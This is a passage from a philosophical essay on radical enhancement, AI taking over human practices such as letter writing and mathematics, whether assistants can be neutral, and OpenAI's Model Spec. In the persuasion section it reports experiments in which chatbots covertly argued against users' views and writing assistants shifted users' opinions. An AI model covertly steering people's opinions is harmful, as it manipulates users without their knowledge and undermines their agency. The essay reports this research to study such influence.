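Agar also argued that people are right to take no interest in what the radically enhanced would do all day, because they can't accurately imagine doing it. This proves little, since seven-year-olds can't accurately imagine doing most of what adults enjoy either, and so take no interest in it. Danaher (2014) also notes in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* that the argument covers only internal goods. For external goods, Agar would rather rely on machines outside the body, as astronomers rely on telescopes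 without building them into their eyes. In effect, he recommends replacement to get the results without changing the people. But if machines find all the proofs, mathematicians may lose the activity that suited them even though they keep their human minds.

### A life nobody can preview

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that only a vampire can understand why. Paul thinks the person can't imagine a vampire's life well enough to compare it with their current one. They can't rely on their friends either, because the bite may have changed what the friends want.

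Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and changes what they care about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Descriptions don't help much, just as nobody can explain light blue to someone who has never seen colour. A person who wants to choose based on what the new life would be like is therefore stuck, because they can find out only by making a choice they can't take back.

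The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several replies to Paul's argument. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling. Paul answers that in that case the transformation may already have happened. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul responds that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing based on what their own experience would be like.

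These replies work fairly well for parenthood because there are billions of parents to ask. They are much less useful to the person in the second case, who has nobody to ask and no equivalent of a younger sibling to practise on. Even statistics from later volunteers might mislead. Sarah Moss points out that people learn little from hearing they have a 50% chance of a wonderful experience unless they know they don't belong to a smaller group with a much lower chance. And volunteers who praised their new lives would be in the same position as the vampires. Ordinary people could still check some things, such as whether the volunteers kept their promises and stayed close to their children.

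Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. That would make the decision rational for a curious person. But curiosity gives no basis for choosing between two unknown lives, and it seems a weak reason for a decision that also affects a spouse or child.

### Weighing a future self

Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves at different times, with the present self choosing for all of them. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that the present self should give some weight to the future selves who will live with the choice, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices. Someone who spent twenty years learning mathematics with an ordinary mind might therefore owe that younger self some weight in deciding whether to replace that mind.

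Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through a decision about adopting a child, and his numbers also fit the second case. Suppose the person now values their ordinary life at 12 and the enhanced life at 8, but would value the enhanced life at 128 once they had it. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the enhanced self one quarter, the enhanced life scores

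(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38

The ordinary life stays at 12, because the person's values don't change if they do nothing. So the enhancement ranks higher, even though the person doesn't currently want it. It ranks higher whenever the enhanced self gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight.

Now suppose the person is eager, and values the enhanced life at 128 and the ordinary one at 120. After the enhancement, almost everything bores them, and they value the enhanced life at 12 and going back at 8. Enhancement then scores 99, compared with 120 for staying the same. The change was a mistake, even though the person would have agreed to it beforehand and would refuse to reverse it afterwards. An assistant could not have detected the mistake by asking whether they wanted the change before it and whether they were glad of it after.

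The calculation depends on numbers that nobody has. It also assumes that a score of 128 means the same for the enhanced self as for the present one, which is doubtful if the two minds have little in common. If the scores are comparable, an operation that made people easy to please would score very well. Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a future self like another person, when the difficulty is seeing that self as one's own.

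A government nudges people when it steers them by how it presents a choice. Pettigrew thinks a nudge towards a life-changing decision is legitimate only if the person's weighted values favour the decision both before and after they make it. If the person hasn't decided how much weight to give their future self, the government needs strong evidence of the weight they would choose. If it nudges them without that evidence, it abuses its power by shaping what citizens want. A company whose assistant advises millions of people has similar power, and may also sell the implants.

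### Growing into new values

Agnes Callard doubts that people usually change their values in a single decision. Someone who wants to appreciate classical music starts before they can hear what is good about it. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls their reason proleptic, meaning that they know they grasp the value poorly and are trying to grasp it better. On this account, the future self sets the standard. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) describes the aspiring person as looking up to the self they hope to become and trying to work out how to become that self. Parents and teachers can help, but they can't do this work for them.

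In *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, Thomason (2019) asks how people can tell aspiring from pretending. Someone who takes up yoga may not know whether they are starting to enjoy it or only telling themselves they are, particularly when their friends admire people who do yoga. Thomason also notes that people change without aspiring to, as when someone who exercises early for convenience finds they have become a morning person.

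A single operation would leave the person in the second case no time for this kind of work, and they would wake up with new values they had done nothing to understand. A series of small enhancements would give them time to try each new ability and learn what it is good for. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommended making big decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, for example by moving in together before marrying. But by the tenth enhancement, the person deciding whether to go on may have little in common with the person who began, even if each step looked modest. They would have repeated chances to stop, but they might no longer want to stop where they once would have.

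### When nobody needs the work done

Replacement raises none of these puzzles about who is judging. If AI takes over most human activities, people will have the same minds and the same wish to be useful, but fewer ways to fulfill it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were fairly modest. People still fell ill, for example, but everyone had good free health care. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines that advanced AI goes well and human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes the book's two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy makes even self-improvement pointless. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny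 robots condition their body while they sleep, or to study if AI can edit knowledge into their brain.

The last example is also an enhancement, so the two changes overlap in extreme cases. A person who receives a language by brain editing gains the ability to use it but loses the activity of learning it.

Bostrom is optimistic about such a world. He expects intense pleasure and beauty to make up for any lack of meaning, and thinks AI could design challenges that fully occupied people, which he calls artificial purpose. He also questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything of value, since people could still love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh such pleasures against lost meaning. People also may not take an artificial challenge seriously if they know a machine set it to keep them busy.

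In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work, which he thinks is bad for most people, but worries that automation will cut the link between people's efforts and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. In the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with technology to keep competing with machines. In the Virtual Utopia, they leave practical problems to the machines and devote themselves to games and other activities whose results matter less. Danaher prefers the second, partly because the first could preserve the worst features of working life.

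He draws on Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that forbid this because there would be no golf without them. Suits thought that people in a world without scarcity would have nothing left to do except play games. A scientist there might refuse to look up answers already stored in computers, as people who enjoy crosswords refuse to look up the solutions. But Suits also suspected that many people would be miserable unless they could believe their work was necessary.

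### Chess and Go after the computers

Chess is the longest-running test of whether people keep up an activity that machines do better. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and ordinary phones now run programs that would beat any human player, but people have not lost interest in the game. Chess.com announced its hundred millionth member in December 2022, though many of those accounts are surely idle, and the pandemic and a popular television series had brought in beginners.

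The Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, professionals played better and tried more moves that nobody had made before. But Lee retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat.

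Correspondence chess players, who once sent their moves by postcard, may now consult computer programs under the rules of the main international federation, and the great majority of top-level games end in draws. Over-the-board chess, by contrast, forbids such help, and organisers work hard to catch cheats. Chess seems to have survived as a contest between people because players kept computers out of their games, while using them freely for training.

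This evidence comes from activities that were already games. Chess players have always accepted unnecessary obstacles, and nobody outside the game suffers when they blunder. But a doctor who, for pleasure, insisted on diagnosing patients unaided would risk the patients' health.

Mathematics falls between the two. Students can still prove known theorems for themselves, as Gowers did at 11, and a department could teach them to, in the spirit of Suits's scientist. But people can prove a theorem for the first time only once, whereas each chess game is new. If AI proves theorems first, the department's mathematicians will keep the pleasure of working things out but lose much of the hope of discovery. Spectators support chess champions, but few people would pay to watch someone look for a proof, so the department may also lose its funding.

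Letter writing can survive without becoming a game, even if an AI writes better prose than the letter writer. An old friend wants to hear from a particular person, and better prose can't replace that.

### Helping with each request

It is easier to give informed consent to handing an activity to AI than to radical enhancement. Someone who has written letters for thirty years knows what they would be giving up, and can find out within a month what it is like to have their evenings free. Someone who wants radical enhancement knows only life without it, so an assistant should not promise that they will be glad. It can say that nobody knows what enhanced life is like, and help the person work out which of their reasons depend on knowing. Someone who wants enhancement to solve a particular problem may find that AI can solve it for them without surgery. Some people can't make an informed choice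 about handing activities to AI either. A child whose messages AI has always written lacks the letter writer's experience, so an assistant has more reason to suggest that the child try writing a few.

Someone who lets AI write their letters can go back to writing them next week, although skills fade with disuse. An enhancement might be hard to reverse even if it came with an off switch, because the enhanced person would probably see switching it off much as other people see brain damage. Precautions therefore have to come first. The assistant could propose small steps with long pauses, and ask the person to write down what would count as a failure, such as losing interest in their children. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who tells his wife to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. The person's note should be less severe, since their later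 self may have learned something. In it, they could ask for a pause and a conversation with people who knew them before the enhancement.

Both choices affect other people. When the letter writer stops writing, the old friend loses something specific, and the assistant can suggest that the writer tell her. Enhancement may also affect strangers, apart from any pressure on them to keep up. Agar fears that radically enhanced people would have a higher moral status, and that rescuers at a fire would have to save them before an ordinary person, just as they would save a person before a cat. The review of his book replies that beings with better moral judgement might treat everyone more kindly, including animals. That is possible, but ordinary people would have to rely on that kindness.

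Agar's worry about medical trials is more immediate. He expects few healthy and comfortable people to volunteer for the first attempts at radically longer life, so researchers would pay the poor and desperate to take the risk. The same could happen in trials of intelligence enhancement, and the person in the second case would benefit from them. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi holds that others have a duty not to interfere when people choose who to become. Under that duty, an assistant still could not obstruct the person, but it could find out who the procedure had been tested on and what had happened to them.

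## Can an AI be neutral about people's ways of life?

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life, and their distinctions also apply to an AI assistant that takes a neutral stance.

### What neutrality could mean

Many liberals think a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life, as long as those ideas respect other people's rights. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished two kinds of neutrality. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour any way of life. It is neutral in effect if it doesn't make any way of life more likely to gain or lose followers, or if it compensates when it does. Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in aim but not in effect, and he agreed with Isaiah Berlin that there is "no social world without loss". Free institutions always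 suit some ways of life better than others, and a strict religious community may lose its young people simply because they are free to leave.

In a 1989 article, the philosopher Will Kymlicka defended neutrality of justification, which allows a government to help some ways of life more than others, provided its reasons don't depend on ranking them. Under this standard, a city may build cycle paths to prevent deaths, but not because cyclists lead nobler lives. A policy can be neutral in justification without being neutral in aim. For example, a health service might encourage letter writing because lonely people fall ill more often. It aims to promote one practice, but its reason is health, which people need in almost any way of life.

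Joseph Raz was more sceptical about neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he discusses Alan Montefiore's example of two children who quarrel and each ask their father for support. If the father stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Giving both children the same help wouldn't change that, so to even up the contest he would have to help the younger one more. A demanding practice competing with a convenient replacement is in much the same position as the younger child, and an assistant that treats the two alike can usually predict that the replacement will win.

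### What happens when leaving becomes cheap

Suppose, for example, that 100 people write their own letters. Leaving aside the effort, they value doing so by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each would pay $6 to avoid the effort. If a secretary charges each person $5 to write the letters, handing them over brings a net gain of $6 − $5 = $1, so only the 10 people who value writing at less than $1 will do it. If an AI writes the letters for free, the gain rises to $6 and 60 people hand them over, even though nobody's values have changed and the AI has not argued for anything.

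The assistant could try to restore the balance by helping the people who stay. It could find addresses, remember birthdays and look up what the friend said last time. If that cuts the effort of writing from 6 to 4, then 40 people will still leave, four times as many as before. The assistant can remove all the effort of leaving but not all the effort of staying, because some of that effort, such as thinking of what to say, is essential to writing a letter.

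In this example, the people who leave the practice are better off by their own standards, so the change in numbers is not an objection in itself. Washing machines were not neutral in effect either, and few people want to go back to washing sheets by hand. But the calculation leaves out the friends who receive the letters, and it ignores that each person who leaves may make the practice less rewarding for those who remain.

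An assistant that refused to write people's letters wouldn't be neutral in effect, since it would keep them at a chore they would rather drop. Any design will make some practices more or less popular than they would have been without the assistant, and once everybody has one, it is hard to say how popular they would have been. Designers therefore can't promise neutral effects, but they can find out what the effects are and justify their choices without assuming that machine-written letters are better or worse than human ones.

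Reasons that sound neutral still need checking. An email company may say that it opens every message with a finished draft because users value their time. Time is useful in almost any way of life, so this reason sounds neutral. But if the company also charges by the draft, or never tested a version that opened with a blank page, saving users' time may not be its real reason.

### The perfectionist objection

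Perfectionists believe that some ways of living are better than others and that governments may promote the better ones. Raz was both a perfectionist and a liberal. He thought people need to choose their own lives, but that such choices are worth little if all the options are bad. He therefore thought a government should help maintain a range of valuable options, which it can do by subsidizing them, without forcing anyone to choose them.

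The same argument applies to an assistant. If a student would gain more from struggling with a proof than from reading a finished one, an assistant that treats the two as equally good withholds useful information from the student, and we wouldn't praise a teacher for doing that. Neutrality can also look like indifference, since friends tell each other when they think one of them is about to give up something good.

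Liberals usually reply that the alternative to neutrality is paternalism, which means steering people for their own good because one doubts that they can judge it themselves. Jonathan Quong argued in 2011 that even subsidies are paternalistic, because an official who subsidises opera assumes that citizens would not use the money well enough themselves. This seems too strong as a general claim, because recommending an opera to a friend doesn't insult the friend's judgement.

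The reply is stronger when applied to assistants. A friend who defends letter writing has probably written some letters, knows the person, and is one voice among several. MacIntyre thought people need experience of a practice to judge it from within, and an assistant has none. If its designers made it defend letter writing, it would also repeat their judgement to millions of people who never asked for it. The judgement may still be right, but a mistake would spread much further than a friend's.

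Kymlicka suggested giving individuals tax credits to spend on the cultural activities they consider worthwhile. This would use public money to keep a range of options available without having officials rank them. An assistant could similarly ask which activities a user wants to keep doing and protect only those.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a liberal justification for it. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

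In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention difficulties such as regulation and competition, without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. The model would have even less reason to ask someone to justify giving up letters.

OpenAI divides its guidance into hard rules, which users can't change, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern serious harm and illegality. The defaults are guesses about what people want when they haven't said. Some, such as tone, can shift with the context, while others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI explained in the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that it makes as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

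That version also gave businesses that build on the models a good deal of freedom, because OpenAI trusted that businesses with overly restrictive rules would lose customers. Competition probably discourages apps from nagging people to write their own letters, but it does much less to discourage them from making it too easy to stop, since customers tend to like that at first.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,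 choose and act for themselves. The revision added defaults on agency and following relevant social norms.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how the agency default applies to skills. When a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to build, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. But it shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Where this fits the user's goals, it should also encourage contact with other people and avoid becoming a substitute for relationships.

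In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. Placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give it too much weight.

These defaults are close to neutral because they refer to the user's own goals. A model following them would offer a choice to someone learning Italian who asks for a translation, but would simply translate for a tourist. The person with forty unanswered letters has never said they want to stay good at writing letters, so the skill default gives the model no reason to raise the subject.

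Another passage in the revised Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, might apply here. Under this passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to consequences they had overlooked or to a chance to think more deliberately, and may bring these up when appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This is very close to what Yudkowsky recommended for human friends. The model could therefore tell the letter writer that the old friend may notice the change, and then still provide the drafts.

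The default on social norms leans slightly towards conservatism. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should consider the people who appear in its work or rely on the results, and follow the norms of the setting. It also needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden other people more than social norms allow. Custom therefore gets some weight, but only as long as people keep it up. If a family expects handwritten condolences, the model would have some reason to mention this before drafting one, but it would have none if the family didn't care.

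### Easy examples

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers the revised Spec similar in philosophy to the old one, which he thought was solid. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations favour the same response, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what to do when considerations conflict.

The lava cake example seems open to this criticism. The user had asked for protection against impulses, the check takes one sentence, and nothing serious happens if the model gets it wrong. Suppose instead that someone has sent letters drafted by AI for a year and never mentioned wanting to keep up their writing. The few letters they still write themselves have become clumsier. The model has a reason to point this out because it values agency, but it has also been warned against unwanted lectures. An example like that would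 show how much weight OpenAI gives to each consideration, and people who disagreed could argue with it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company has asked the public where they disagree with its balance, but people need hard cases to see what that balance is.

Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious. The company presented this as retiring style guidance, but he objects that loving humanity is not a style. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with a good character might take more interest in whether people keep their skills, but it would also have more room to act on opinions its users don't share.

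### Should AI support flourishing?

Researchers at universities and several leading AI companies, including OpenAI itself, propose an alternative to this restraint. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment researchers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychologists spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness. Psychologists learned a great deal about illness but could not infer from it what makes a life go well, so they eventually founded positive psychology to study that directly.

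Laukkonen and colleagues picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety rules act like hills that keep the system away from bad regions such as manipulation and flattery. In the wide area between the bad and good regions, the system does no harm but doesn't reliably help anyone live well. They want developers to add something that draws the system towards the good regions. They define positive alignment as developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in a way that varies with the context and that users shape.

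Flourishing here means such things as health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. Most people want these, but an AI guided by them would not treat all practices alike. It might defend writing letters to friends more readily than working alone on a proof, because the benefits of friendship are much easier to measure than the internal goods of mathematics.

Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by asking who sets the goals. They distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their deeper aims, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those aims. People who want a system that simply follows instructions could choose one, and others could choose a system that supports their long-term development.

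This narrows the disagreement with OpenAI. A user who says "help me keep writing my own letters" should get much the same help under either approach. The approaches differ when the user has said nothing, and most people say nothing about most of their habits. If the flourishing system is the default, many people will have consented to it only by not changing a setting. With the plain system as the default, the people most likely to drift out of a practice will be the least likely to ask for help keeping it.

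The comparison with psychology doesn't settle this. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, and hope that positive alignment might likewise prevent failures such as flattery. That is reasonable to test, but unlike most patients who do positive psychology exercises, someone who asks an AI for a birthday note hasn't gone looking for that kind of help.

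### A preference for doing nothing

Models may not behave as their developers want. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published guidelines and found gaps of up to 20%. It covered many kinds of guidelines, so it doesn't show how far any model leans for or against old practices.

More direct evidence comes from moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the responses of several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. It tests for omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to a similar or smaller harm that results from acting. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a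 rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people did.

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that most of the models were biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers then compared models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

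Giving up a practice often feels like an action and carrying on feels like doing nothing, so omission bias could make an assistant favour existing practices without anybody intending it. A bias towards "no" would have a less consistent effect, because it would discourage both someone who asked "Should I stop writing letters?" and someone who asked "Should I keep writing letters?" The advice would sound considered to each user, but the wording of the question would have determined it.

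The dilemmas were about moral conflicts, though, not hobbies or habits. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and developers may since have reduced or reversed the bias.

### How far can an assistant move people?

If an assistant's advice favors one side, that matters more when people follow the advice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An assistant that openly argued for keeping letters, or for giving them up, could evidently be very persuasive.

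Quiet influence seems to be much weaker, at least in politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

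This is fairly reassuring about assistants with a slight, unintended lean. It also suggests that the "discourage" response, in which an assistant argues before it helps, is more than mild friction. If a few minutes of open argument can move people that far on economic policy, it might also move people who are undecided about their letters, some of whom would later wonder whose decision it had been. But an open argument is easier to defend than a hidden one, because the user can see it and answer it.

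Quiet influence may not be as weak when an AI helps people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and a later survey found that their opinions had shifted the same way. They had spent the whole session on the topic, whereas the economic policy came up only now and then in the eight-week experiment. The survey came soon after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted.

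None of these experiments measured whether people kept up a practice. Political opinions are also a poor model for habits, because a person can give up writing letters without forming an opinion about it. In the calculation with 100 letter writers, 50 more people stopped writing without anyone persuading them of anything.

### Many people, similar words

An assistant can be even-handed about whether people write and still influence what they write. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, either alone, with the option of one idea from an AI, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI ideas. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher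 for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none could see the effect on the whole collection.

Using a different assistant may not help much. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. A grieving cousin may find one letter about the river of time beautiful, but if she receives six, from friends who used four different companies' products, she may start to doubt that her friends wrote them.

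The narrowing does not affect everyone equally. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with and without an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians', and moved the Indians' writing towards American styles in content as well as phrasing. The AI tended to propose pizza and Christmas, so an Indian participant who wanted to write about something else had to reject or correct the suggestion.

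Presumably nobody designed that assistant to promote Christmas, and its designers could have justified every suggestion as the most likely continuation of the sentence. The assistant was probably neutral in aim and in justification, but it still made writing as an Indian more work than writing as an American. Developers could reduce that extra work by training on more Indian writing or by learning from what each user has written before. But with the second approach, someone who wants to stop writing the way their family does would keep getting suggestions in that style.

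## What is owed to those who stay when others leave a practice?

Each of the 100 letter writers in the earlier calculation decided alone and could keep writing even if the others stopped. But in most practices, people need others to take part. A chess player needs opponents, and a mathematician needs colleagues who will read a proof and students who want to learn from it. People who leave can therefore end a practice for others who would have liked to stay.

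### How one departure can empty a club

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this can happen even when hardly anyone wants it to. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a chess club with 100 members. The least attached member has a threshold of 0 and will leave whatever the others do. The next has a threshold of 1 and will leave once one other person has left. The thresholds rise in steps of one up to 99, for a member who would stay until everyone else had left.

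When the first member leaves, the member with a threshold of 1 follows. Two people have now gone, so the member with a threshold of 2 leaves too, and the club loses members one at a time until nobody remains. If the second member had liked the club slightly more and had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first member would still have left, but nobody would have gone second, and the other 99 would have stayed.

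Although 99 of the 100 members are the same in both clubs, an outsider would probably conclude that the first club's members had lost interest in chess and that the second club's loved it. Granovetter warned that what a group does is poor evidence of what its members want.

An AI can change the outcome without recommending that anyone stay or leave. Suppose the members of the second club get a program that plays at exactly their level and chats pleasantly about the game. Almost all of them would still rather play people, but one of the two members with a threshold of 2 now finds staying home a little more attractive. That member's threshold falls to 1, and all 100 leave. An assistant could also save the first club by finding one wavering member a lift on Thursdays.

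Real thresholds don't rise in such neat steps, but a smoother distribution can be just as fragile. Departures stop when the share of members who have left equals the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. In a large community whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, departures stop at about 4%. If AI lowers every threshold by one percentage point, they continue until almost everyone has left.

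Nobody has measured such thresholds for mathematics or letter writing, and the model leaves out a good deal. A member may care only whether two particular friends still come, and new people may join. Members can also talk to one another, so if they see the danger, they can agree to keep meeting until the summer and then decide together. An assistant that advises one member at a time usually can't tell whether that member's departure would be harmless or would lead everyone else to leave.

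By Robert Nozick's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the last chess player has no complaint against the other 99. Nozick imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how attractive each person is. The most attractive woman and man choose each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last pair can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought that even their choice was voluntary, because everyone who had narrowed it had a right to act as they did.

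That seems correct as far as rights go, since nobody should have to play chess on Thursdays so that someone else has an opponent. But people who leave can still owe something short of staying. A member who promised to coach the juniors until the summer should keep that promise. A mathematics department owes more than a club member, because it admitted doctoral students who turned down other careers to learn to find proofs there. It may stop offering that training to newcomers, but it should let those students complete it.

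### When staying means falling behind

People may also leave a practice because those who left earlier have gained an advantage over them. Suppose ten equally good mathematicians apply for one post, and each applicant's chance is proportional to the number of theorems they have proved. AI triples that number for anyone who uses it.

| Applicants who use AI | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
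|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| One | 25% | 8.3% |
| Nine | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| All ten | 10% | – |

Each applicant does better by using AI, whatever the others do, but when all ten use it, their chances are the same as if none of them had. If they all loved finding proofs themselves, they have given that up for nothing. An assistant that gave each of them honest advice would have helped cause this.

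The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice hockey players in 1973. Many thought it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. A player could choose not to wear a helmet and still want a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Enhancement could create the same pressure. If a few lawyers took a safe drug that let them work through the night, clients might come to expect overnight work, and colleagues who wanted to sleep would have to take the drug or accept slower careers.

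A rule against AI in mathematics would have drawbacks that a helmet rule doesn't. An engineer may need one of those extra theorems, and didn't agree to wait longer for it so that mathematicians could enjoy finding it.

### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematicians' dispute began before AI had solved the most famous problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, and according to Universiteit Leiden (2026) its writers spent several months bringing together different points of view. The introduction to Harris (2026), *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, explains that Michael Harris of Columbia University helped write the declaration to preserve his discipline's autonomy. The declaration lists five values that AI threatens, including that mathematicians decide for themselves where research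 should go and that nobody should need proprietary equipment to understand an argument. It warns that the harm often falls hardest on students and people early in their careers.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." Three days later the 25 Fields medallists published their declaration. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, as Doğan noted in his response for Proofs and Prompts.

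Tao and the other medallists warned that even AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them. A few months earlier, Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett reports that by September, Tao thought companies were racing to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society. That week, a group of mathematicians also launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

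Competition was already changing how mathematicians treated one another. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's complaint that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has time to develop. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which also hurts those who never use AI, because they depend on colleagues sharing unfinished work.

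On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists who had signed, found that they covered every major open problem he had mentioned in public during his career. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines of code. A computer can check that many lines, but a person who wants to know why the hypothesis is true needs something shorter.

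Ordinary mathematicians were meanwhile taking up AI quickly. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* tracked papers posted online before peer review. The share that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) examined all 152 new papers that appeared in two fields between 14 and 18 September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics and eight for other things, such as language or figures. Only six stated that no AI was used, and 85 had no statement. De Bie thinks the true share that used AI for the mathematics was probably higher than the third that reported it. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

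This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades but may not be one. The models improved during the same months, and authors became more willing to disclose their use of AI. De Bie himself wrote to about 300 of them asking for a statement. Some mathematicians would have started using AI even if no colleague had, because it helped with a problem they cared about.

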